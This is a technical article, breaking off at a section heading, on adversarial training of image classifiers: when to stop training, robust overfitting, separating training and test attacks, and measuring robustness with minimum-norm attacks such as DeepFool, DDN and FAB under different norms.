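# When to Stop Adversarial Training: Stopping Rules, Overfitting and Tests on Unseen Attacks

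## What the training loop repeats and why it needs a stopping rule

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model harder to fool by alternating two steps. An attack searches for slightly altered inputs that the current model gets wrong, and the model then trains on those inputs with their correct labels. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, for which You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, call it the most common defence. The loop has no natural end, because each time the model changes, the attack can usually find new inputs that fool it. Whoever trains the model therefore has to decide when to stop and which measurement to base that decision on.

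### Adversarial examples, threat models and budgets

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial example" for an input altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled correctly and shifted its pixel values up or down by 0.007, about the smallest difference that an 8-bit image file can record. The two pictures look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet's label changed from "panda" to "gibbon" (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

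Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a linear model, which multiplies each of an image's n entries by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m, shifting every entry by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by εmn. No single entry changes visibly, but a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 entries, so the tiny shifts add up. They hypothesised that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same method to work, and it worked on a wide variety of them.

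An attacker allowed to make any change could replace the panda with a gibbon, so a defence needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into goals, knowledge and capabilities. The attacker's goal may be to cause any wrong label or a particular one. The attacker's knowledge can range from full access to the model and its weights ("white-box") to none. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes white-box access as the most common test setting, because it permits the strongest attacks. Image research mostly limits capabilities with a perturbation budget ε, the largest change an attack may make, measured in a chosen norm. The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any pixel value, so a budget of 8/255 lets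 the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still gets right under a named attack with a named budget; robust error is the remainder. The attack must be named because the same network can score very differently under different attacks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2018) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and attacked it with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The network got 87.3% of unaltered test images right, 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack. When the attacker had to build the seven-step examples on a separately trained copy of the network, the figure was 64.2%. Every adversarial example an attack finds is real, but the attack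 may miss others, so robust accuracy under any particular attack is at best an upper limit on the true figure. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robots among other systems, warns against comparing attack success rates across threat models at all.

### The objective and two ways of approximating it

Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim of adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum:

```
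min_θ  E_(x,y)~D [ max_(δ∈S)  L(θ, x + δ, y) ]
```

In this formula, x is an input and y is its correct label. δ is the change the attacker adds to x, and S is the set of changes the threat model allows, for instance all those with ℓ∞ norm at most ε. L is the loss, which grows as the model with weights θ does worse on the altered input. The inner maximum is the largest loss that any allowed change can cause for this input. E averages that maximum over pairs (x, y) from the data distribution D, and training looks for the weights θ that minimize this average.

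Finding the inner maximum exactly is NP-hard, as Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, point out, so in practice an attack stands in for it. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues, which takes a single step:

```
x_adv = x + ε · sign( ∇_x L(θ, x, y) )
```

The gradient here is with respect to the image, not the weights. Its sign shows whether raising or lowering each entry of the image would increase the loss. FGSM keeps only the sign and moves every entry by the whole budget in the direction that increases the loss.

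Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and looks again after each one:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point and move every entry by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
3. If an entry now differs from the original by more than ε, pull it back to the limit. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until k steps are complete.

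For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, both in brightness units. If an entry is already 7 above its original value, a step up of 2 puts it 9 above, and the projection brings it back to 8 above. Each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, so training with k steps takes about k + 1 times as long as ordinary training.

Danskin's theorem partly justifies training on whatever the attack returns. If the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum, the gradient at that altered input gives a change of weights that lowers the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition quite holds, because common network units have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Their experiments suggest that the gradients are good enough anyway. But the justification still depends on how strong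 the attack is, since the model never trains on an example that the attack failed to find.

### Two forms of the loop

The usual form attacks each batch of training data and trains on the result at once. For a training run of several epochs (passes through the data), it looks like this:

```
PER-BATCH LOOP
for each epoch:
    for each batch (x, y):
        δ ← attack(θ, x, y)        # FGSM, or k steps of PGD
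        θ ← θ − η · ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ, y)
    save a checkpoint
```

The symbol η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights. The loop uses each adversarial example for one update and then discards it. Goodfellow and colleagues trained this way in 2014, giving equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, that were trained the same way with three-step PGD.

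In the other form of adversarial training, the model stays fixed while the attack runs over the whole data set. The adversarial examples it finds are collected, and the model is then retrained with those examples. One pass through these steps is called a round.

```
ROUND-BASED LOOP
N ← empty set
repeat:
    θ ← train(original data + N)
    new ← adversarial examples against this fixed θ that N lacks
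    N ← N + new
until new is empty, or another stopping rule applies
```

This version follows the RAD algorithm from *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (Li, Vorobeychik and Chen, 2016). They had spam filters in mind, so they altered only the malicious messages. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues had tried an approach in between, mixing a pool of adversarial examples into the training set and continually replacing a random part of the pool with new ones.

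The practical difference is that the round-based loop keeps old examples, so a later model can't easily regain an earlier weakness. The loop also has a built-in stopping rule, which is to stop when the attack returns nothing new. It must reach that point if the attack can return only finitely many different inputs, and in the experiments of Li and colleagues it did so after 5 to 20 rounds. With images, pixel values are so finely graded and starting points so random that two attack runs will hardly ever return the same picture, so the rule needs a looser definition of "nothing new" before it can end the training.

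### Why a falling training loss is a poor signal

In ordinary training the data stay fixed, so a lower loss means the model fits the same examples better. This comparison fails in the per-batch adversarial loop because the altered inputs depend on the weights. In *On robust overfitting*, Tian and Mao (2023) describe update t as an attack on the current weights that turns the original data distribution into a new one, followed by an ordinary gradient step on the new distribution. The step changes the weights, which changes the attack's output, so the next update uses a different distribution. Losses from different points in training are therefore measured on different data.

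The loss can fall because the model has become harder to fool or because the attack has become worse at fooling it. Mądry and colleagues saw the second when they trained networks with FGSM at a large perturbation budget. The networks fitted the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces and showed no robustness to PGD. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that images altered by a one-step attack that uses the true label can become easier to classify than clean ones, because the model learns to exploit regularities in how the attack builds them.

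Training against a strong attack solves only part of the problem, because the network can still overfit. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks against PGD, the training loss fell steadily, and their wide CIFAR-10 network ended with 100% accuracy on attacked training images but only 45.8% on attacked test images. The training loss can also keep falling while robust error on new data rises. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*.

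The round-based loop has a form of the same problem. During retraining, the loss covers examples that fooled earlier models but does not account for what would fool the new one. The exception is when RAD stops because the attack produces no new examples. The attack's best response to the final classifier is then already in the training set, so the training loss includes it. Li and colleagues used this to prove that the final loss is an upper bound on the lowest achievable loss under attack. The guarantee applies only to the training data and that attack. It does not cover a real attacker who searches better, or a variant of the algorithm that discards old examples.

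Since the loss cannot settle the matter, whoever runs the loop has three separate decisions to make:

- When does a single attack run end? Usually after a fixed number of steps. Gowal and colleagues used ten, having found no significant gain from more, and noted that fewer than seven often produces models whose gradients mislead the attack.
- Which checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, should survive? It need not be the last.
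- When do the rounds end? In the per-batch loop, the corresponding choice is the number of epochs.

Goodfellow and colleagues found a sensible early way to choose the number of training epochs while working with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The existing method stopped training once error on held-out clean images had gone 100 epochs without falling. During adversarial training, that error stayed nearly flat, so it was little help in deciding when to stop. Error on attacked held-out images still changed, so they used it to choose the number of epochs, then retrained on all 60,000 images for that many epochs.

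A small mistake in a stopping rule can keep it from ending the loop. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, print a per-batch loop with a target for robust accuracy and a maximum number of iterations. The loop continues while accuracy is at or below the target *or* the iteration count is at or below the maximum. Read literally, this condition keeps the loop running past the maximum until accuracy exceeds the target, so a model that never exceeds it trains forever. Replacing "or" with "and" would make the maximum a real cap.

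### Separate attacks for training, validation and testing

In machine learning, training data are used to fit the weights, validation data to make choices such as when to stop, and test data to measure the final score. These sets are kept separate because a model will score too well on any data used to fit or choose it. Attacks need the same separation. A model can adapt to the peculiarities of its training attack, and choosing the checkpoint with the best score under an attack favours checkpoints on which that attack happens to fail. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing only with the training attack, even when it is the strongest one known, because training has already adapted the defence to that attack.

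Gowal and colleagues used different attacks for training, validation and testing. They trained with ten-step PGD and validated with forty-step PGD on 1,024 images outside both the training and the test set, keeping the weights with the highest robust accuracy on those images. For the test, they ran three further attacks on the full test set, with up to 200 steps and ten restarts. Two were versions of AutoPGD, from a standard suite called AutoAttack, and the third was MultiTargeted. Testing only with a weaker attack can overstate robustness. One of their models, trained with a variant of adversarial training called MART, scored 71.08% under twenty-step PGD but 60.63% under the stronger set. They attributed the gap to gradient masking, in which a model's gradients fail to lead the attack to adversarial examples that exist close by.

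Forty-step PGD searches for longer than ten-step PGD but in the same way, so it may well miss the same adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues think nearly identical attacks add little evidence. Even the three test attacks that Gowal and colleagues use all follow gradients. The full AutoAttack, which Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) describe as the standard benchmark in *Does simple trump complex?*, also includes Square, an attack that doesn't need access to the model's internals. Using the shorter set seems to have made little difference here, since its results on two published models came within 0.06 percentage points of the AutoAttack leaderboard. It might have mattered more on a model with badly masked gradients.

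A test attack should search differently from the training attack, but it has to stay within the same threat model for the result to count for or against the original claim. Breaking an ℓ∞ defence with a larger perturbation budget or a rotation shows a weakness outside that threat model.

The comparison with data sets also has a limit. A few thousand new test images give a fair estimate for the rest because they come from the same source as the old ones. Attacks have no such common source, so a model that withstands four of them may fall to a fifth, and its average over the four does not predict this. Carlini and colleagues therefore put most weight on adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of a particular defence in order to break it.

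## Measuring robustness by the smallest perturbation that works

A robust accuracy figure applies to one perturbation budget, and models that score alike at that budget can still differ in robustness. Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024), in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, compared two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one with ordinary training and one trained on images with random noise and other random alterations. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 (about 0.031, where pixel values run from 0 to 1), their attack left the first with 0% accuracy and the second with 1.4%, so the two looked about equally weak. But the smallest change that fooled the second was about twice as large on average, at 0.0102 against 0.0052. Both distances are well below the budget.

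Measuring the smallest perturbation that fools the model doesn't require choosing a budget in advance. It can also show progress early in training, when robust accuracy at the target budget may still be close to zero.

### The distance to the decision boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, define the robustness of a classifier at an image x as the size of the minimal perturbation there:

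```
Δ(x) = min ‖r‖₂   such that   k(x + r) ≠ k(x)
```

Here k(x) is the label that the classifier gives to x, and r is the change to the image. To score a whole classifier, they take the smallest perturbation r(x) that an attack finds for each test image and average its relative size:

```
ρ_adv = mean over test images of  ‖r(x)‖₂ / ‖x‖₂
```

This is the classifier's average robustness. A value of 0.02 means that the smallest change that flips the label has, on average, 2% of the image's norm. Because the change is divided by ‖x‖₂, the same change gives a larger ratio on a dark image. Subtracting the average colour from every image before training also makes ‖x‖₂ smaller and the ratio larger. Later work mostly reports ‖r‖₂ itself.

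For a linear classifier with two classes, the distance has an exact formula. Let f(x) = wᵀx + b, with the sign of f deciding the class. The decision boundary is the set of points where f is zero, so a perturbation that reaches it must satisfy wᵀr = −f(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |wᵀr| is at most ‖w‖₂‖r‖₂, so ‖r‖₂ can't be smaller than |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂. A perturbation that points straight along w reaches this minimum:

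```
r* = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²        ‖r*‖₂ = |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂
```

If w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4), then f(x) = 20 and ‖w‖₂ = 5, so x is at distance 20/5 = 4 from the boundary. The smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary is (−2.4, −3.2), which moves x to (0.6, 0.8), where f is zero. Multiplying w and b by ten would make f(x) ten times larger without moving the boundary, so a high score alone does not show robustness.

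### How DeepFool works

The boundary of a deep network is curved, so the linear formula is only an approximation. DeepFool applies it repeatedly. With two classes, the steps are:

1. Compute f and its gradient at the current point.
2. Pretend that f is linear, with the gradient in place of w, and take the step −f·∇f / ‖∇f‖₂².
3. If the sign of f has not changed, return to step 1 from the new point.
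4. Add up the steps and multiply the total by 1.02, to carry the image just past the boundary.

The loop usually ends in fewer than three passes.

With many classes, the original class has a separate boundary with each other class, where their two scores are equal. DeepFool estimates the distance to each boundary by dividing the gap between the two scores by the norm of the difference between their gradients, then steps towards the nearest boundary. Suppose class A scores 2 points below the original class, with a gradient difference of norm 4, and class B scores 3 points below, with a norm of 10. The estimated distances are 0.5 and 0.3, so DeepFool steps towards the boundary with class B, even though B has a lower score than A. It recomputes all the distances after every step, and the nearest boundary may change.

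Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that this greedy procedure may miss the smallest perturbation. It stops at the first label change without checking whether a closer one exists.

### Why the measuring attack matters

The same paper measured undefended networks with three attacks: FGSM, DeepFool and the slower optimisation method that Szegedy and colleagues had used in 2013. These are some of the average robustness scores:

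| Network and data | FGSM | DeepFool | 2013 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.047 | 0.0019 | not measured |

Suppose a training team decides to stop once average robustness reaches 0.1. Measured with FGSM, the NIN network scores 0.12 and passes before any adversarial training. DeepFool finds perturbations about a fifth as large that fool the same network, which puts the network's robustness at less than a quarter of the target. This better measurement took 1.1 seconds per image, compared with 0.18 for FGSM.

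Part of the gap comes from how the comparison used FGSM. It applied the same ε to every image, the smallest that fooled 90% of the data, so images that a much smaller ε would have fooled still received the full perturbation. FGSM also changes every pixel, which makes the perturbation large in the ℓ2 norm. When distances are measured in ℓ∞, the gap for NIN narrows to a factor of three.

Like robust accuracy, a measured distance is an upper bound on the true figure, because the attack may have missed a smaller perturbation. DeepFool's 0.023 shows that NIN's true distance on those images is below 0.1, while FGSM's 0.12 alone doesn't show whether it is. If training stops when the measured distance reaches a target, it may therefore stop too early but not too late.

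DeepFool's own upper bounds can also be loose. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, attacked several networks with DeepFool, the well-known Carlini–Wagner attack and their own attack, DDN. They then kept the smallest perturbation that any of the three had found for each image. These are the mean ℓ2 distances on MNIST:

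| Training | DeepFool alone | Best of three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None against attacks | 1.97 | 1.38 |
| PGD, by Mądry and colleagues | 4.96 | 1.69 |
| DDN | 3.94 | 2.45 |

DeepFool ranks the PGD-trained network first, while the tighter measurements rank the DDN-trained one first. The PGD training used ℓ∞ attacks, so an ℓ2 comparison favours the DDN-trained network. No fixed correction would repair DeepFool's ranking, because it overestimates the distance by a factor of 1.4 on the undefended network and 2.9 on the PGD-trained one. On CIFAR-10 the factor falls instead, from 4.0 to 2.3. If the factor grows between two checkpoints of one training run, the measured distance can rise while the true distance stays the same.

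### DDN, FAB and FMN

The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for small perturbations by minimizing a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and a term for misclassification. The best weight differs enormously between images, from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ on MNIST, so the attack has to repeat its search with many weights. DDN (decoupled direction and norm) avoids the weight by handling the direction and the size of the perturbation separately:

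```
δ ← 0,  ε ← 1
repeat K times:
    g ← loss gradient at x + δ, rescaled to length α
    if x + δ already fools the model:  ε ← 0.95 · ε
    otherwise:                         ε ← 1.05 · ε
    δ ← (δ + g), rescaled to length ε
    clip x + δ to valid pixel values
return the smallest δ that fooled the model
```

DDN uses the gradient to set the perturbation's direction, then shortens the perturbation by 5% if it fools the model and lengthens it by 5% if it doesn't. Near the decision boundary, the perturbation alternates between success and failure. Each such pair of steps multiplies its length by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the attack searches in fine steps for the smallest length that works. On MNIST, Rony and colleagues came within 5% of the Carlini–Wagner distances with 100 gradient computations instead of about 54,000. On 1,000 ImageNet images, DDN took under ten minutes, while the Carlini–Wagner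 attack took more than 35 hours. This speed makes it practical to measure distances repeatedly during training.

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces FAB, which keeps DeepFool's linear approximation and adds a pull towards the original image. FAB projects both the current point and the original image onto the estimated boundary, then moves to a weighted average of the two projections. When the label changes, it moves a tenth of the way back towards the original image and continues from there, following the boundary to closer points. Each run ends with a short search along the line to the original image, and further runs can start from random points near that image. Across MNIST and CIFAR-10, average robust accuracy over several ℓ2 budgets was 56.1% under DeepFool and 35.6% under FAB with 100 starts.

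FAB also works against one kind of gradient masking, in which very large network scores make the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss round to zero. Multiplying all the scores by a constant can therefore weaken PGD on that loss, but it doesn't change the estimates from FAB or the linear distance formula. One CIFAR-10 network whose only defence was a special loss function kept 90.2% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. Dividing its scores by a million and taking larger steps reduced its accuracy under PGD to 2.5%, and FAB reduced it to 0.3% without any adjustment.

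The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) extends DDN's idea to the ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms (ℓ0 counts the changed entries). *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) describes two main changes to DDN. DDN always rescales the perturbation to length exactly ε, which hampers the search in other norms, so FMN only requires the length to be at most ε. Until it finds a first adversarial example, FMN also sets ε with the linear distance formula instead of growing it by 5% at a time. After that, it adjusts ε by ever smaller percentages to settle close to the boundary.

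The results of all these attacks depend on their settings. Pintor and colleagues ran each attack with the best settings for each image and again with one setting for the whole data set. On a heavily defended MNIST network, the median ℓ2 distance under FAB was 2.97 with individual settings and 16.30 with a common one. The medians were 0.79 and 1.15 under DDN, and 0.94 and 1.56 under FMN. Running only FAB with a common setting would have overestimated this network's median distance at least twentyfold.

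### What the benchmarks found

Researchers who propose a new attack usually choose their own test conditions. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) gave 102 implementations of 20 attacks the same limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. An attack scores 100% if, on every image, it matches the smallest perturbation found by any competitor. On CIFAR-10 in the ℓ2 norm, DDN scored 92.9% and FMN 90.8%, while the two DeepFool implementations scored 40.6% and 32.3%. FAB did not reach the top five in any norm, but the limit puts it at a disadvantage, because with 100 starts it would have only about six iterations for each.

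A fixed-budget attack can also estimate the smallest perturbation that works if an outer search looks for the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds. Used this way, AutoPGD tied with DDN. But the choice of software library can matter as much as the choice of attack. Cinà and colleagues found that AutoPGD's ℓ1 score on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.9% in the original code to about 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, where a default of five random starts used up the passes too soon. A team that updates its library mid-project could see its robustness figures jump even if the model hasn't changed.

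No single attack scored 100%, because different attacks do best on different images. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, therefore built groups of minimum-norm attacks and kept the smallest distance for each image. They allocated a limited number of passes to the attacks where these helped most, and some attacks were included with only 100 to 200. On 13 defended models not used to choose the groups, the ℓ2 group matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 with 4,000 passes, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. The ℓ∞ group matched or beat it on 10 of the 13. Scores in both benchmarks are relative to the best distances in their own pool of attacks, so even a perfect score doesn't show how far below those distances the true minimum lies.

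### Lower bounds and their errors

A lower bound, a distance within which no adversarial example exists, would close that gap. Exact methods can compute one for small networks, but as Croce and Hein note, they don't scale to the networks in common use. CLEVER estimates the bound with less computation. It samples random points around an image, records the steepest gradients among them and uses extreme-value statistics to estimate the steepest slope anywhere nearby. Dividing the difference between the class scores by that slope gives a distance that should be safe.

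Siedel and colleagues tested CLEVER's lower bounds against attacks on 500 images. For the upper bound, they took small PGD steps until the label changed, ran a second attack suited to the norm, and kept the smaller distance. CLEVER was wrong whenever its lower bound was larger than a perturbation that had fooled the model. In ℓ2 this happened for about 15% of images on the ordinary classifier, 18% on the one trained with random noise and 14% on an adversarially trained one. In ℓ∞ it happened for 54% of images on the noise-trained classifier, where the average lower bound, 0.0128, was larger than the average upper bound, 0.0102. These shares are minimums, since a better attack might expose more errors.

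The noise-trained classifier probably did worst because CLEVER samples at random. Training on random noise flattens the slopes measured at random samples but leaves steep directions that an attack can find. More samples helped, but in ℓ2 the most careful setting still took 19 to 32 hours for 500 images. Until a fast and dependable lower bound exists, the best estimate is the smallest distance found by any of several different attacks, which is still an upper bound.

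### Robust accuracy at every budget

One set of minimal perturbations is enough to calculate robust accuracy at any budget. If d(x) is the smallest distance found for image x, an attacker with budget ε fools the model on exactly those images where d(x) is at most ε. In the notation of Scionis and colleagues:

```
ρ(ε) = share of test images with d(x) > ε
```

Plotting ρ against ε gives a curve that starts at clean accuracy and falls towards zero. PGD would need a new run for each point on the curve. In Croce and Hein's experiments on CIFAR-10, PGD with 100 starts took 31,900 seconds to cover five ℓ2 or ℓ∞ budgets, while FAB with 100 starts covered all budgets in 12,093 seconds.

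The whole curve is useful because two models' curves can cross. Scionis and colleagues found that 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in an ℓ2 ranking when the budget changed. The ranking of checkpoints from one training run could also change, in which case the best checkpoint would depend on the budget.

### Mean, median and low quantiles

A stopping rule usually needs a single number, and each common choice can be calculated from this curve. The median distance is the budget at which robust accuracy falls to 50%. The 20% quantile, which separates the most fragile fifth of images from the rest, is the budget at which robust accuracy falls to 80%. The mean of d(x) equals the area under the whole curve.

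These numbers can disagree completely. Take two invented models and ten images:

- Model A has distances 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 2.0 and 5.0.
- Model B has distances 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second-smallest distance (20% quantile) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.25 | 70% | 100% |

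A is almost twice as robust as B by the mean, but most of its lead comes from two images that were already very hard to attack. The median shows no difference. An attacker with a budget of 0.25 fools A on three images and B on none, and only the low quantile reflects this. A quantile is the natural choice for a rule meant to guarantee some level of robust accuracy, because "at least 80% robust accuracy at ε" and "a 20% quantile above ε" are nearly the same requirement. The mean is better for comparing weak models like the two at the start of this section, which a fixed budget doesn't distinguish.

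### Misclassified inputs and failed attacks

Before averaging the distances, evaluators have to decide how to count two groups of images. The first is images the model gets wrong without any attack. DeepFool's definition measures the distance from the predicted label, whether or not it is correct, so an image that the model confidently misclassifies adds to the model's average robustness. Pintor and colleagues and Siedel and colleagues give such images a distance of zero, which agrees with the robust accuracy curve.

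Misclassified images need no perturbation, so they count as zeros and can make a low quantile useless. The NIN network misclassifies 11.5% of clean test images, so its 10% quantile is zero however robust it is on the rest. But if misclassified images are left out, the quantile goes up when a later checkpoint starts to misclassify its most fragile images, because they are no longer counted. It is safer to keep the zeros and choose a quantile well above the clean error rate, such as the 25% quantile for this network.

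The second group consists of images on which the attack fails. Rony and colleagues leave them out of the mean, which can make an improved model look worse. If four images have distances of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the mean is 2. If the model then improves so much on the last image that the attack fails, the mean drops to 1. Leaving out failures also stops the average from being an upper bound on the true mean. For instance, DeepFool's score of 4.96 on the PGD-trained MNIST network leaves out the 8.4% of images on which it failed.

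The same authors replace each failure with the distance to a plain grey image when they compute the median. That distance is a valid upper bound on the smallest perturbation, except for images of the class the model assigns to plain grey. Siedel and colleagues use the largest distance found for any other image, which is a guess. Pintor and colleagues count a failure as an infinite distance, which rules out a mean but doesn't affect the median as long as the attack succeeds on more than half the images. The failure rate should appear next to any of these figures, since a sudden rise in failures can come from gradient masking as easily as from real robustness.

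### Tracking the distance during training

Yan, Guo and Zhang (2018), in *Deep Defense*, used DeepFool's ratio both to train networks and to follow their progress. With q(x) = ‖r(x)‖₂ / ‖x‖₂, they minimized:

```
Σ L(x, y)  +  λ · Σ_correct exp(−c₁ · q(x))  +  λ · Σ_wrong exp(c₂ · q(x))
```

The first sum is the ordinary loss. The second penalizes correctly classified images that lie close to the boundary, and the third penalizes misclassified images that lie far from it. Their main MNIST experiments used c₁ = 25, so a correctly classified image with a ratio of 0.02 adds 0.61 to the second sum, and one with a ratio of 0.2 adds only 0.007. They chose an exponential penalty because, with a linear one, a few extremely robust images dominated the total and the fragile ones improved too little. A few extremely robust images can also dominate the mean when it is used as a stopping signal.

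During fine-tuning on MNIST with Deep Defense, clean test accuracy and average robustness both passed the original network's level within three epochs and were still rising at the end, so neither measure gave a reason to stop. With fine-tuning on a fixed set of DeepFool examples, clean accuracy kept rising while average robustness fell, so a stopping rule based on clean accuracy would have let the run continue.

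DeepFool was used both to train these networks and to measure their robustness, so the gains needed to be checked with another attack. For a fully connected MNIST network, the mean ℓ2 distance rose from 0.81 to 1.64 under DeepFool and from 0.84 to 1.58 under Carlini–Wagner, so nearly all of the improvement remained under the second attack. For a small CIFAR-10 network, the distance doubled under DeepFool but grew by only 62% under Carlini–Wagner, so measuring with DeepFool alone would have overstated the benefit of the training.

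Yan and colleagues also measured an undefended NIN network on CIFAR-10, trained by the same procedure that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used. Its average robustness was 0.042, compared with 0.023 in the earlier paper. The difference may come from how the two teams prepared the images, but with a threshold of 0.03, one undefended network would pass and the other would fail. Copying a target from another paper is therefore risky. A team has a better basis for setting one if it first measures its own undefended network.

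## Choosing the norm in which perturbations are measured

A target distance also requires a choice of norm. Two models can rank in opposite order under different norms, so this choice can determine whether training stops.

### What each norm counts as small

For a change r with entries r₁ to rₙ, the three usual norms are:

```
‖r‖₁ = Σ |rᵢ|        ‖r‖₂ = √( Σ rᵢ² )        ‖r‖∞ = max |rᵢ|
```

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values between 0 and 1. Common budgets for it are 12 in ℓ1, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 8/255 in ℓ∞. An attacker can concentrate a budget or spread it evenly (one step is 1/255):

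| Budget | Concentrated | Spread over all 3,072 values |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 = 12 | Four pixels go from black to white | About 1 step each |
| ℓ2 = 0.5 | One value moves by 128 steps | 2.3 steps each |
| ℓ∞ = 8/255 | One value moves by 8 steps | 8 steps each |

The ℓ1 budget suits an attacker who changes a few pixels a lot, while the ℓ∞ budget suits one who changes every pixel slightly. The ℓ2 budget limits the sum of the squared changes and falls between the two.

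The norm also affects how an attack changes the input. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) defines the steepest step as the one that raises the loss fastest for a given step length in the chosen norm. In ℓ∞ this step changes every entry by the same amount, as FGSM does. In ℓ2 it follows the gradient, and in ℓ1 it changes only the entry with the largest gradient. Changing one entry at a time is slow, so Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, built an ℓ1 attack that changes all entries whose gradients exceed a chosen percentile.

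### The distance formula for any norm

The ℓ2 distance for a linear classifier, |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂, is one case of a general formula. For other norms, Hölder's inequality takes the place of Cauchy–Schwarz: |wᵀr| is at most ‖w‖_q ‖r‖_p when 1/p + 1/q = 1, and some r attains this limit. The smallest change that reaches the boundary therefore has size:

```
d_p(x) = |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q        with  1/p + 1/q = 1
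```

The ℓq norm is the dual of the ℓp norm. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, while ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are duals of each other. The ℓ∞ distance therefore depends on the sum of the absolute weights, and the ℓ1 distance on the largest absolute weight.

Suppose two hypothetical models each have 100 features, and f(x) = 1 for both at a given input. Model A has one weight of 1 and 99 weights of zero. Model B has 100 weights of 0.1.

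| Distance | Divide f(x) by | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | Sum of absolute weights (1 and 10) | 1 | 0.1 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length of w (1 and 1) | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ1 | Largest absolute weight (1 and 0.1) | 1 | 10 |

An ℓ∞ attacker can shift all of B's features at once, and 100 shifts of 0.1 lower f by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Against A, 99 of those shifts have no effect. An ℓ1 attacker does better against A, where changing the one relevant feature by 1 lowers f by the same amount. A rule that stops training at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.5 therefore passes A and fails B, while a rule that stops at an ℓ1 distance of 5 does the opposite. No ℓ2 threshold can separate the two models because their ℓ2 distances are equal.

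Tramèr and Boneh proved that this conflict is unavoidable for some data. In their task, one strong feature is +1 or −1 and usually matches the label. Each of d weak features is mostly noise, with variance 1 and a mean of +η or −η depending on the label. Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. The weak features then add up to about +300 or −300, with a standard deviation of 100, so the sign of their sum almost always matches the label. An ℓ1 change of 2 can turn the strong feature from +1 to −1, but it hardly affects the sum. An ℓ∞ change of 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 0.06, which moves the sum by 600, enough to take it from +300 to −300, while hardly changing the strong feature. Averaged over these two attacks, every classifier has an error of at least 50%, which is no better than always guessing the same class. Photographs are far more complicated than this task, so the theorem doesn't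 show how severe the conflict is for them.

### Converting budgets between norms

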